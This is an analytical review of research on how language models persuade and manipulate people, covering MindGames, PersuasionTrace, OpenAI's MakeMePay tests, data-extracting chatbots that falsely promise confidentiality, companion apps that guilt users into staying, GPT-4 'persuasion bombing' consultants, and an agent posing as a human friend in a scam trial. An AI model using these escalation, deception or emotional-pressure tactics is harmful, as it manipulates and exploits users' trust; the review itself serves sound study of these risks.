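*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game that a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the target knows and wants. The target chooses among three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose A and knows all nine effects. The target knows five of them and starts out preferring C. It would choose A if it learned a particular two of the other four effects, but B if it learned all four. The persuader can withhold facts but cannot state false ones.

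The target is a program that takes every statement at face value, answers questions truthfully and volunteers nothing. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask. A persuader that instead reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

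Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of facts, $7^n$ avoid both harmful ones. Subtracting $6^n$ for each helpful fact removes the sequences that leave it out, and adding $5^n$ restores those that leave out both, which were subtracted twice. The probability that a sequence includes both helpful facts and neither harmful one peaks at 7.5 percent when $n$ is 6.

In the hidden condition, 124 people won 29 percent of their games. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won about 18 percent, which was not significantly better than the 10 percent that the researchers allowed for luck. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78 percent of its games and people won 22 percent. The model was good at working out what to say when it understood the target, but it rarely found out enough about the target by itself.

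o1-preview's opening messages help to explain why. On average, it revealed 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed 0.5 and asked more questions. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20 percent by the third and 29 percent by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight. In this game, extra turns therefore helped only persuaders who used the early ones to ask questions, because a persuader could not take back a harmful fact it had already revealed.

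Moore and colleagues also tried changing the game to encourage questions, with 20 games per version. With a hint to ask about preferences, o1-preview asked more often but did not win more. Showing it an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60 percent. When it had to pick each move from a menu of questions and disclosures, it won 80 percent of games. Weaker models such as GPT-4o also asked more questions in these versions but won no more often, apparently because they couldn't use the answers.

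### Persuasion without questions

People are easier to persuade than this program, and in different ways. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested a newer OpenAI model, o3, against the program and then against human targets. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values. In another, they used their own values, which the researchers had measured with a survey. The figures show how often the target chose the persuader's proposal:

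| Target | What the persuader knew | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the program in the hidden condition, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, not far below the human average of 6.1. But it revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and often revealed too much. With human targets, it asked about one question every two games and still revealed a lot, yet it did at least as well as human persuaders. In the hidden role-play games, the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time.

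Some of the difference arose because human targets cooperated. They volunteered what they wanted, so the persuader had less need to ask questions. When two proposals looked equally good, a person could choose the one the persuader wanted without losing anything, whereas the program kept its first choice. People playing a role almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. Much of o3's success in these games therefore did not harm the target.

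The scores from the hidden games with people are also weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. Moore and colleagues compared them with the 7.5 percent baseline, which they had calculated for the program. A person choosing at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, about as often as the human persuaders succeeded. Many targets did change their minds, since all of them had started out preferring another proposal, but there was no comparison group that chose a second time without a conversation. The 43 percent for o3 comes from only 23 games.

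The gap between o3's hidden and revealed scores gives a rough idea of how much successful probing would help an agent like it, because the revealed condition supplies the information that good questions would have uncovered. The gap was 59 points with the program, 15 points with people playing a role (not significant) and 51 points with people using their own values. That last gap comes from only 18 revealed games and 23 hidden ones, and it stops being significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. In the much larger political experiments, giving models information about participants made little difference to persuasion.

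MindGames shows that an agent can persuade people without probing them, but it does not show that AI systems cannot probe. Both OpenAI models are now old, and the seller that Liu trained in 2026 learned to probe several buyers to find the most profitable one.

### Reading hesitation

An agent that asks few questions has to rely on inference. In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow a target's changing wishes in 525 written dialogues. In one of them, Bob tries to persuade Alice to tour a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. At each stage, models answered multiple-choice questions about what both characters wanted, believed and intended.

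GPT-4o identified the persuader's goal 99 percent of the time but chose correctly among three descriptions of the target's willingness only 50 percent of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 69 percent, while three graduate students scored 85 percent. Models made most of their errors about willingness in the middle of a dialogue, when the target was wavering. An escalating agent most needs to judge willingness correctly at that point, because it has to choose between pressing harder and backing off.

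The test is less informative about refusals because the target ends up agreeing with the proposal or considering it in every dialogue, so a model never has to recognise someone who keeps refusing. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, also supplied most of the reference answers on the target's willingness. The researchers then checked a sample of 100 dialogues and found high agreement between annotators.

### Getting people to reveal themselves

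Questions may work better if they don't feel like questions. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. The researchers built these from three open models, each with four sets of instructions:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect information.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every message.
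- The user-benefits chatbot first helped with whatever the person wanted, then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models refused to collect personal information when the researchers simply told them to, but complied when the instructions gave them a role such as a detective building a profile.

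All three collecting strategies drew out significantly more information than the ordinary chatbot. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports a difference of up to 12.5 times. The reciprocal chatbot collected the most, although Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the user-benefits chatbot would. People also saw the reciprocal chatbot as little riskier than the ordinary one. Its promise of confidentiality would be a lie in a real attack, so the strategy combines deception with a pleasant manner.

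*Power of Words* (2025), a smaller experiment with 84 people, tested a chatbot that adapted its communication strategy to the user while seeking particular information. Users often saw its behaviour as empathetic and friendly, so people who look for an interrogator's tone will miss this kind of probing.

These experiments support the claim that an agent can learn about people by talking to them, but give less support to the claim that it needs a long conversation. All 12 chatbots in the larger experiment held conversations, so it compared ways of asking within a conversation and did not test a questionnaire. A friendly one-page questionnaire might also collect a great deal of information. The chatbots also did not have to use what they learned to get a better deal, a step GPT-4o failed at in MindGames.

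### A small request before a large one

The classic evidence for escalation comes from Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, who studied what psychologists now call the *foot-in-the-door* technique. A caller asked women at home a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller phoned again and asked whether a team of five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing its household products. Other groups had a different first call or none at all, with 36 women in each group:

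| First call | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| Answered the questions | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller did not ask the questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organisation, with no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22.2% |

The third group makes this a better test of escalation than most experiments with AI. It was contacted as many times as the first group but received no small request, so the 25-point difference between them comes from the request rather than from familiarity with the caller. However, the groups were small, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

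Later research suggests the typical effect is smaller. The difference between people who answered the questions and people who got no first call corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Meta-analyses since the 1980s, including Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's in 1984, have generally found average correlations of around 0.1 to 0.2. If about a third of people agree overall, a correlation of 0.15 means the two groups' agreement rates differ by 14 percentage points.

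A single chat may also be a poor setting for the technique. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* reports that it fails when the same person makes the second request. It still worked in Freedman and Fraser's experiment, where the same caller made both requests, but three days passed between them. A dialogue agent that asks for a small favour and then a large one a minute later has neither a different requester nor a delay. An operator could arrange both by having another agent make the second request on another day.

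Escalation does not always work on AI counterparties either, and its success on a simulated person can depend on how researchers build the simulation. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, repeated Freedman and Fraser's experiment on characters played by Llama-3-70B. In a standard simulation, few characters agreed to the large request, and a small first request made no significant difference. When asked to explain their answers, the characters cited privacy and security. After the researchers added modules for emotion, self-image and imagining future events, 55.6 percent of the characters who had performed the small request agreed to the large one, close to the human figure.

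### A large request before a small one

Asking in the opposite order, with the larger request first, can also work. This is called the *door-in-the-face* technique. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. After everyone refused, they asked the students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who received only the zoo request. Among students who heard about both options but were asked only to do the zoo trip, 25 percent agreed, so the contrast between the two requests explains little of the effect.

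FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful direct replication by Genschow and colleagues in 2021, with similarly high rates of agreement. In SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, the replication team writes that further analyses support an explanation based on reciprocity, in which the requester seems to have made a concession and the other person feels they should make one in return.

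A seller who asks for $400 and then $300 can do better than one who offers a single price, even if refusing $400 has no effect on buyers. Reciprocity would give the seller a further advantage, because the door-in-the-face technique would lead some buyers to accept $300 who would have refused it as an opening price. This technique suits a chat better than the foot-in-the-door technique because it relies on the same requester coming back straight away.

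But the technique may work poorly for getting money. The University at Buffalo reports that its researchers found it effective at getting people to agree to the smaller request, but far less effective at getting them to hand over cash. A dialogue agent that uses it could therefore get many promises but much less money.

### Escalating or just asking for little?

In 2025, an OpenAI test called MakeMePay produced what looks like the first half of a foot-in-the-door strategy. One model plays a con artist instructed to manipulate the other player into making a payment. The other player, GPT-4o, plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57 percent of 1,000 conversations, more often than any other model tested. But OpenAI's deep research model took more money, 21 percent of the total available.

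OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-4.5's strategy of requesting small sums, such as by saying that "even just $2 or $3" would help. If every payment had been $3, GPT-4.5 would have collected less than 2 percent of the money. A $3 request starts an escalation only if a larger request follows, and OpenAI does not describe one. Measuring success by the share of conversations that end in any payment favors a model that asks for as little as possible.

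Even success with a larger second request would not prove that the small one had made anyone more willing to give. Suppose that 57 out of 100 people would give $3, and that 15 of those 57 would also give $20 whether or not they had given $3 first. The agent asks everyone for $3, then asks the 57 who paid for another $20. The second request succeeds 26 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent if the agent had asked all 100 people for $20 first. The rate is higher only because the $3 request screened out the 43 people who would have refused both.

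The small request is still worth making. It brings in $171, and the agent then collects $300 from the 15 people who give $20, without pressing the 43 who refused to give $3. Scam operators screen their victims in a similar way. A researcher would test whether the small request also changes people by randomly assigning half of them to receive it, asking both halves for $20, and counting everyone, including those who refused to give $3. A foot-in-the-door effect would mean that more than 15 percent of the first half gave $20. The other half should have an equally long conversation without a small request, like the women in the 1966 experiment who only heard about the organisation.

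A companion test, MakeMeSay, measures whether a model can steer a conversation without making an open request. The manipulator has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o is not told about the game until the end, and the manipulator loses if GPT-4o can then guess the word. GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of the time and deep research 24 percent, although deep research took more money in the other test. GPT-4o has no reason to avoid saying "crate", so a high score shows that a model can hide its aim, but not that it can overcome reluctance.

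OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

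## Does repeated pressure wear people down within one conversation?

If pressure wears people down, the same push should have more effect late in a conversation than early. A buyer who gave up nothing after the seller's first two refusals might give up $5 after the third and $15 after the fourth. When the counterparty can only say yes or no, each new request should be more likely to succeed than the last. A rising total of successes doesn't show this, because the total can rise even if every request has the same chance of success.

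For opinions, let $b_t$ be a person's rating after the agent's message number $t$, on a scale where higher numbers are closer to the agent's position. The gain from that message is

$$\Delta_t = b_t - b_{t-1}$$

and erosion predicts that the gains grow. Ratings of 30, 32, 37 and 48 would fit, while 30, 45, 49 and 50 would not. A persuader that opens with its best argument could see its gains shrink even while resistance weakens, so shrinking gains count against erosion without ruling it out.

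### Opinions tend to move early

Most persuasion experiments record only a first and a last rating. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a platform where people give a rating from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader. The persuader, GPT-5, argued against whichever side the person leaned towards. Its instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to about 300 characters.

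The researchers looked for patterns in 84 chats about the statement "Social media are making people stupid". In each chat, the person and GPT-5 sent four messages each. In 44 chats, people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. In the other 40, they ended about 44 points closer. This second group moved a lot early, then went part of the way back and settled. If repeated pressure wore people down, they would instead move little at first and more later.

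The division into two groups is less informative than it looks. The researcher chooses how many groups the clustering method returns, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. People who began with a high rating were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because their ratings had more room to fall. Answering the same question after every message may also have encouraged people to settle on a number, and four short messages put little pressure on them.

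Longer conversations show a similar decline. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 266 Americans and 50 controversial topics. GPT-4o argued against each participant's opinion for at least ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed statement instead. Another model compared each participant's consecutive messages and recorded whether their stance had changed. The researchers use "human turn" to mean two consecutive messages from a participant and the chatbot's reply between them.

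Stance changes became less common by about 1.6 percentage points per turn and were rare from turn 21. These counts include people who hardened against the chatbot as well as people who moved towards it. There was also little persuasion overall. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after a chat with the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after the fixed statement, not a significant difference.

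Participants could leave after ten minutes and five messages, so the late turns include only those who chose to continue. If the people most open to persuasion had made up their minds and left, stance changes would have become rarer even if the chatbot was wearing the others down.

Continued contact with the same persuader can also make people harder to persuade. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that an AI persuader became less persuasive to the people paired with it as the experiment went on. They suggest that people may have learned to recognise the AI's style, or that its fluency may have stopped seeming new.

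None of these results settles whether people give in to demands. A person can agree to a request without changing their mind, and opinion ratings would not show that they had agreed. The participants in PersuasionTrace and in the 50-topic experiment also had little reason to give in, because agreeing would not have stopped the messages. By contrast, a buyer who accepts the price, or a user who agrees to stay a little longer, gets some relief from the pressure.

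### Simulated people give in to repetition

Testing pressure on people is slow and can be unethical, so researchers often use a *simulated target*, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. PersuasionTrace suggests that simulated targets could appear to wear down under repeated pressure even if people don't. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that sends the same sentence every turn, stating either that the proposition is true or that it is false. They compared it with GPT-5 over four turns, using the same propositions and starting beliefs.

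An ordinary prompted model acting as the simulated target moved 7.6 points more for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. In one case, about government censorship of the Internet, it moved 89 points under bare repetition and less than one point under GPT-5's arguments. Giving the model a description of how the relevant beliefs fit together widened the gap between the persuaders from 7.6 to 9.8 points.

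Moore and colleagues propose a simulated target whose beliefs are stored outside the language model in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities in which a change in one belief affects others. For the statement about social media, a supporting belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. At each turn, a language model breaks the persuader's message into separate arguments and scores them, a formula updates the beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

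An argument's direction is $u$, which runs from -1 (against the persuader's goal) to 1 (strongly for it). Its force $f$ combines its relevance to a belief with how well its style suits this particular target. For an argument in the persuader's favour, the update multiplies the odds of the belief by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1 + f u)$$

Suppose the target gives a belief a probability of 30 percent, and an argument has $f = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$. The ratio is 1.4, and the probability rises to 37.5 percent. Three more arguments of the same strength would raise it to about 46, 54 and 62 percent. The formula has no term for patience or tiredness, so the ratio stays at 1.4 and the target never becomes easier to persuade, even as the effects of the arguments accumulate.

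The Bayesian target moved 6.9 points less for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. When GPT-5.4 rated how human the targets seemed, the Bayesian one scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and the two prompted models scored about 64. In a stricter test, Moore and colleagues started each simulated target from a real person's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of similar people. The Bayesian target's average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both prompted models. They treat this gap as only preliminary evidence.

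The choice of target can change which persuader looks best. Among six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the naive persuader came first against one prompted model, second against the other, and last against the Bayesian target. Moore and colleagues assumed that people would resist the naive persuader but did not test this. It is reasonable to assume that people would resist an 89-point move, since the illusory truth effect is far smaller.

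Simulated targets respond differently from people even to a single message. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with users of a debate forum who had reported whether an argument changed their view. The models' judgements agreed only slightly with the users' own, and some models were too resistant while others were too receptive. A simulated buyer's concession after a sixth demand is therefore weak evidence that a human buyer would concede.

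### Pressure in response to a challenge

An agent can respond to a person's resistance by increasing its pressure. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work. They were asked to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

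When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting material. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After more challenges, it combined claims about its credibility with further arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the wider study included 244 consultants.

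The study documents a clear case of escalation after resistance, and apparently nobody had instructed GPT-4 to sell anything. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the person may be "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh doesn't report how often consultants gave in, or whether they did so more often after the fifth challenge than after the first, so the effect of the pressure on them remains a conjecture.

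It would also be hard to tell weariness from reasonable agreement here. A consultant who asks for justification and receives more figures may accept the recommendation because the figures are convincing. To separate the two, researchers could give GPT-4 a recommendation they know is wrong and randomly assign consultants to receive either its usual replies or brief, neutral restatements. If more consultants accepted the wrong recommendation after the usual replies, and those replies contained no new evidence, the rhetoric would be the likely cause.

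### Pressure in response to a goodbye

Leaving a conversation is a form of refusal, and researchers can time it to the second. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot.

In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the people who have talked most are the most likely to give the app a chance to respond to a goodbye.

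The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the farewell were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss.

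Some apps also use their buttons to pressure users. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app that begs users to stay and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The bot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional company's app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

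| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

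All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports increases of up to 14-fold in users' activity after saying goodbye. That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who received a neutral reply sent almost nothing. The most effective reply, which hinted at something unsaid, gained 82 seconds of use and about three messages.

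The hook also did not significantly raise people's intention to quit or to criticise the app to others, or their view that the company was liable or deserved to be sued. Grabbing the user's arm and pleading neediness raised all four. The study measured the intentions and views of people who read one exchange on an invented app, so the harm to a real company could be greater or smaller. A user who meets the same hook every evening may stop falling for it. A later summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

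The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 percent of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Most people still intended to leave, but the reply had delayed them. People who received the hook stayed out of curiosity. With the other tactics, many people answered politely and some answered angrily. Statistical analysis linked anger to more messages but not to more time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

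The experiment randomised only one manipulative reply, so it cannot show whether a second or third plea works better than the first.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the length of the earlier conversation mattered. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye, then gave them either the hook or a neutral reply. The hook worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of friendly chat. The result might differ if the extra ten minutes were spent applying pressure, or if the plea relied on guilt.

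### When the counterparty is an AI system

In some settings, language models give way under pressure more readily than people do. In the 50-topic experiment, GPT-4o began each debate with an assigned position opposed to the participant's. By the end, it moved an average of 1.19 points on the five-point scale, or 1.48 when it had information about the participant. It usually ended closer to neutral without switching sides. Jiang and colleagues found that personal stories and emotional appeals from participants prompted GPT-4o to shift about as often as logical arguments did.

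That seems to conflict with how GPT-4 held its position against the consultants, but the two studies differed in both task and measure. GPT-4 was defending its own analysis, while the model in Jiang and colleagues' study was defending an opinion that the researchers had assigned to it. Jiang and colleagues asked the model for a new rating after the debate, while the consultancy study classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies. These measures can give different results because a model can argue hard for a conclusion in one message and abandon it when someone asks a new question.

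Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, avoided this difficulty by checking beliefs outside the conversation. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether posts were hateful, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again but kept this check out of the transcript so that it would not influence later turns.

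The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, kept its correct answers only 3.5 percent of the time, and 82.5 percent of its changes came at the first message. These figures imply that roughly 80 of every 100 answers changed immediately. Most of the other 20 changed over the next three messages, with a little under half of the remaining answers changing at each one. The first message was the most effective, so the model had little resistance for later messages to wear down.

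Other models held out more often. GPT-4o-mini resisted all four messages 72 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so 49 percent of the time, more often than the version of Qwen 2.5 with ten times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues also report the average turn at which each model changed its answer, which reached 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini on hateful posts. The average can exceed four, the number of persuasive messages, because it counts a change at a final check as turn 5 and no change at all as turn 6. A high average therefore mostly means that the model often held out rather than giving in late.

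A second version of the test, in which the models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, comes closer to showing erosion. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each round until the change. A measurement taken only at the end would have missed this decline.

But each round added another message in favour of the wrong answer, so confidence may have fallen because arguments accumulated, rather than because the models became less resistant to each one. Selecting only conversations that ended in a changed answer also favours those in which confidence was falling. Asking models for their confidence made them less resistant in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. In people, by contrast, repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to strengthen it.

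All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and their results vary too much to predict how a current model would behave. The tests also measure only stated beliefs, and Geng and colleagues found that a model's actions can keep changing after its stated position has settled.

### Other reasons for a late concession

If a human buyer refuses a price four times and accepts it the fifth time, repeated pressure may have worn the buyer down, but several other causes would produce the same transcript.

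The buyer might have received new information, since each of the seller's messages can contain another fact about the bicycle, true or false, and the fifth might be the one that persuades the buyer. Repeating a request without adding anything, as the naive persuader did, excludes this explanation. Huang and colleagues also used repetition as one of four kinds of appeal, but their main results average it with logical, emotional and credibility appeals.

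Unlike erosion, fatigue can occur without pressure. An hour of pleasant conversation can tire a buyer as much as an hour of haggling. If fatigue explains the concessions, people should concede just as often after a neutral conversation of equal length. The effect of fatigue also depends on what the agent is asking for. A tired person may accept a price to end the conversation, but if a chatbot repeatedly asks them to stay, the easiest response is to close the app.

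Politeness is better documented. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply to their goodbye, 42.8 percent answered courteously, and some reassured a chatbot that had just pleaded with them. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had grabbed them by the arm in role-play. Someone who finds it rude to refuse a fifth time may say yes without becoming any more willing to pay. Researchers could test for this by letting people confirm or cancel the deal afterwards, without the agent seeing or replying. Many of those who agreed out of politeness should then cancel.

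Finally, the success rate may rise with repeated requests because the people who resist most have left. Suppose 50 of 100 buyers never give in and the other 50 each have a 20 percent chance of giving in to each request. After each request, half of the remaining firm buyers leave, while the persuadable buyers stay until they give in. The first request succeeds with 10 percent of the buyers present, the third with 14 percent and the fifth with 17 percent. The rate rises as it would if pressure wore buyers down, but no buyer has become easier to persuade. As a share of the original 100 buyers, successes fall from 10 percent at the first request to 4 percent at the fifth.

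## What do days or weeks of contact add?

The pressure experiments lasted minutes. Over days or weeks, an agent can become part of someone's routine and hold back its real request until the person trusts it, like the adviser in Sobel's model who tells the truth about small decisions and lies about a large one. The results of two studies of longer contact seem to conflict. In one, nearly half the participants installed an app after an AI partner they had chatted with for a week asked them to. In the other, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views for eight weeks and hardly changed them.

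### How romance scams use time

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examines romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger builds an online friendship or romance with someone and then steers them into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, focusing on scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

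The insiders described three stages:

1. **Screening.** Workers message large numbers of strangers and ask about their jobs, families and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.
2. **Trust-building.** Over weeks or months, workers chat with the remaining people under an invented identity and gradually present themselves as good with money.
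3. **Extraction.** A senior specialist brings the victim onto the fake platform, where early investments appear to do well and the victim can often withdraw real money. The specialist then presses for larger, more urgent investments, and invents fees when the victim tries to cash out.

For a long time, one victim refused to invest. The scammer praised this caution, then asked only for help managing his own account. That small request led to larger ones.

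Screening had already removed the people most likely to refuse, so the losses in the last stage do not prove that the weeks of friendship changed anyone. The syndicates' staffing is better evidence of an effect. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on the first two stages, so a syndicate that could get the same money without the long friendships would need far fewer workers. But some of that work is screening, and forced labour is cheap enough that a syndicate might tolerate a lot of wasted effort.

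All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work, mainly for translating, polishing messages and drafting replies. None described a system that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model, though Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to change that.

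### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial to find out whether an AI system could build the trust. They told participants, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a study of online relationships. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was a dialogue agent running on commercial language models, with instructions to pass as human. It had a persona, a plan for each day and summaries of earlier chats.

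Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each partner. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The 22 people who finished trusted the agent significantly more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. The agent persuaded 46 percent of them to install its app, compared with 18 percent for the human partner.

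Participants praised the agent as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". Its warmth may not fully explain this. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 experiment on trust in conversational AI, a chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on trust, although people in that experiment did not think they were talking to a human friend. The agent in the scam trial was also very engaging, and participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

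A few participants suspected during the week that the agent was an AI, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed real differences earlier but had no reason to act on them.

### Was it the week that did it?

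The trial compared an AI with a person after a week of contact. Neither partner asked anyone to install an app on day one, so the trial doesn't show whether a week of contact works better than a day. If 40 percent of people would have installed the agent's app on the first day, the week of friendly conversation added very little.

A single conversation can lead people into bad choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. The experiment included no week of trust-building, though people might be more careful with their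 savings than with virtual funds.

The gap between the agent and the human partner is also less certain than the percentages make it look. Of the 22 participants, about ten installed the agent's app and about four installed the human's. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time if all four also installed the agent's app, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did.

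Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, citing a lack of time or interest. Because losing interest is one way to resist a manipulator, everyone who withdrew could be counted as having refused, which lowers the rates to 31 and 13 percent.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some participants may have preferred a productivity app, or wanted to do a friend a favour. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants could also have thought that installing the app was one of the study's tasks. And installing a harmless app takes little effort, whereas victims of romance-baiting can lose their savings.

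A better test would use one agent and one app, and randomly assign people to receive the request on the first day or the seventh. It would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 46 percent.

### Does a good record make a lie more effective?

In Sobel's model, the client learns after each decision whether the adviser told the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much this feedback matters. In their experiments, people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, a language model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the model still had.

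When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model that had always been right 67 percent of the time and the model that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, people could not tell from the conversations which model to trust, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right.

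The good record mainly preserved trust that people already had. They relied heavily on the models from the start and became warier only when feedback exposed mistakes. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a model with a perfect record moved people's confidence 14 points further than one that had been right half the time, but it did not persuade significantly more of them to switch answers.

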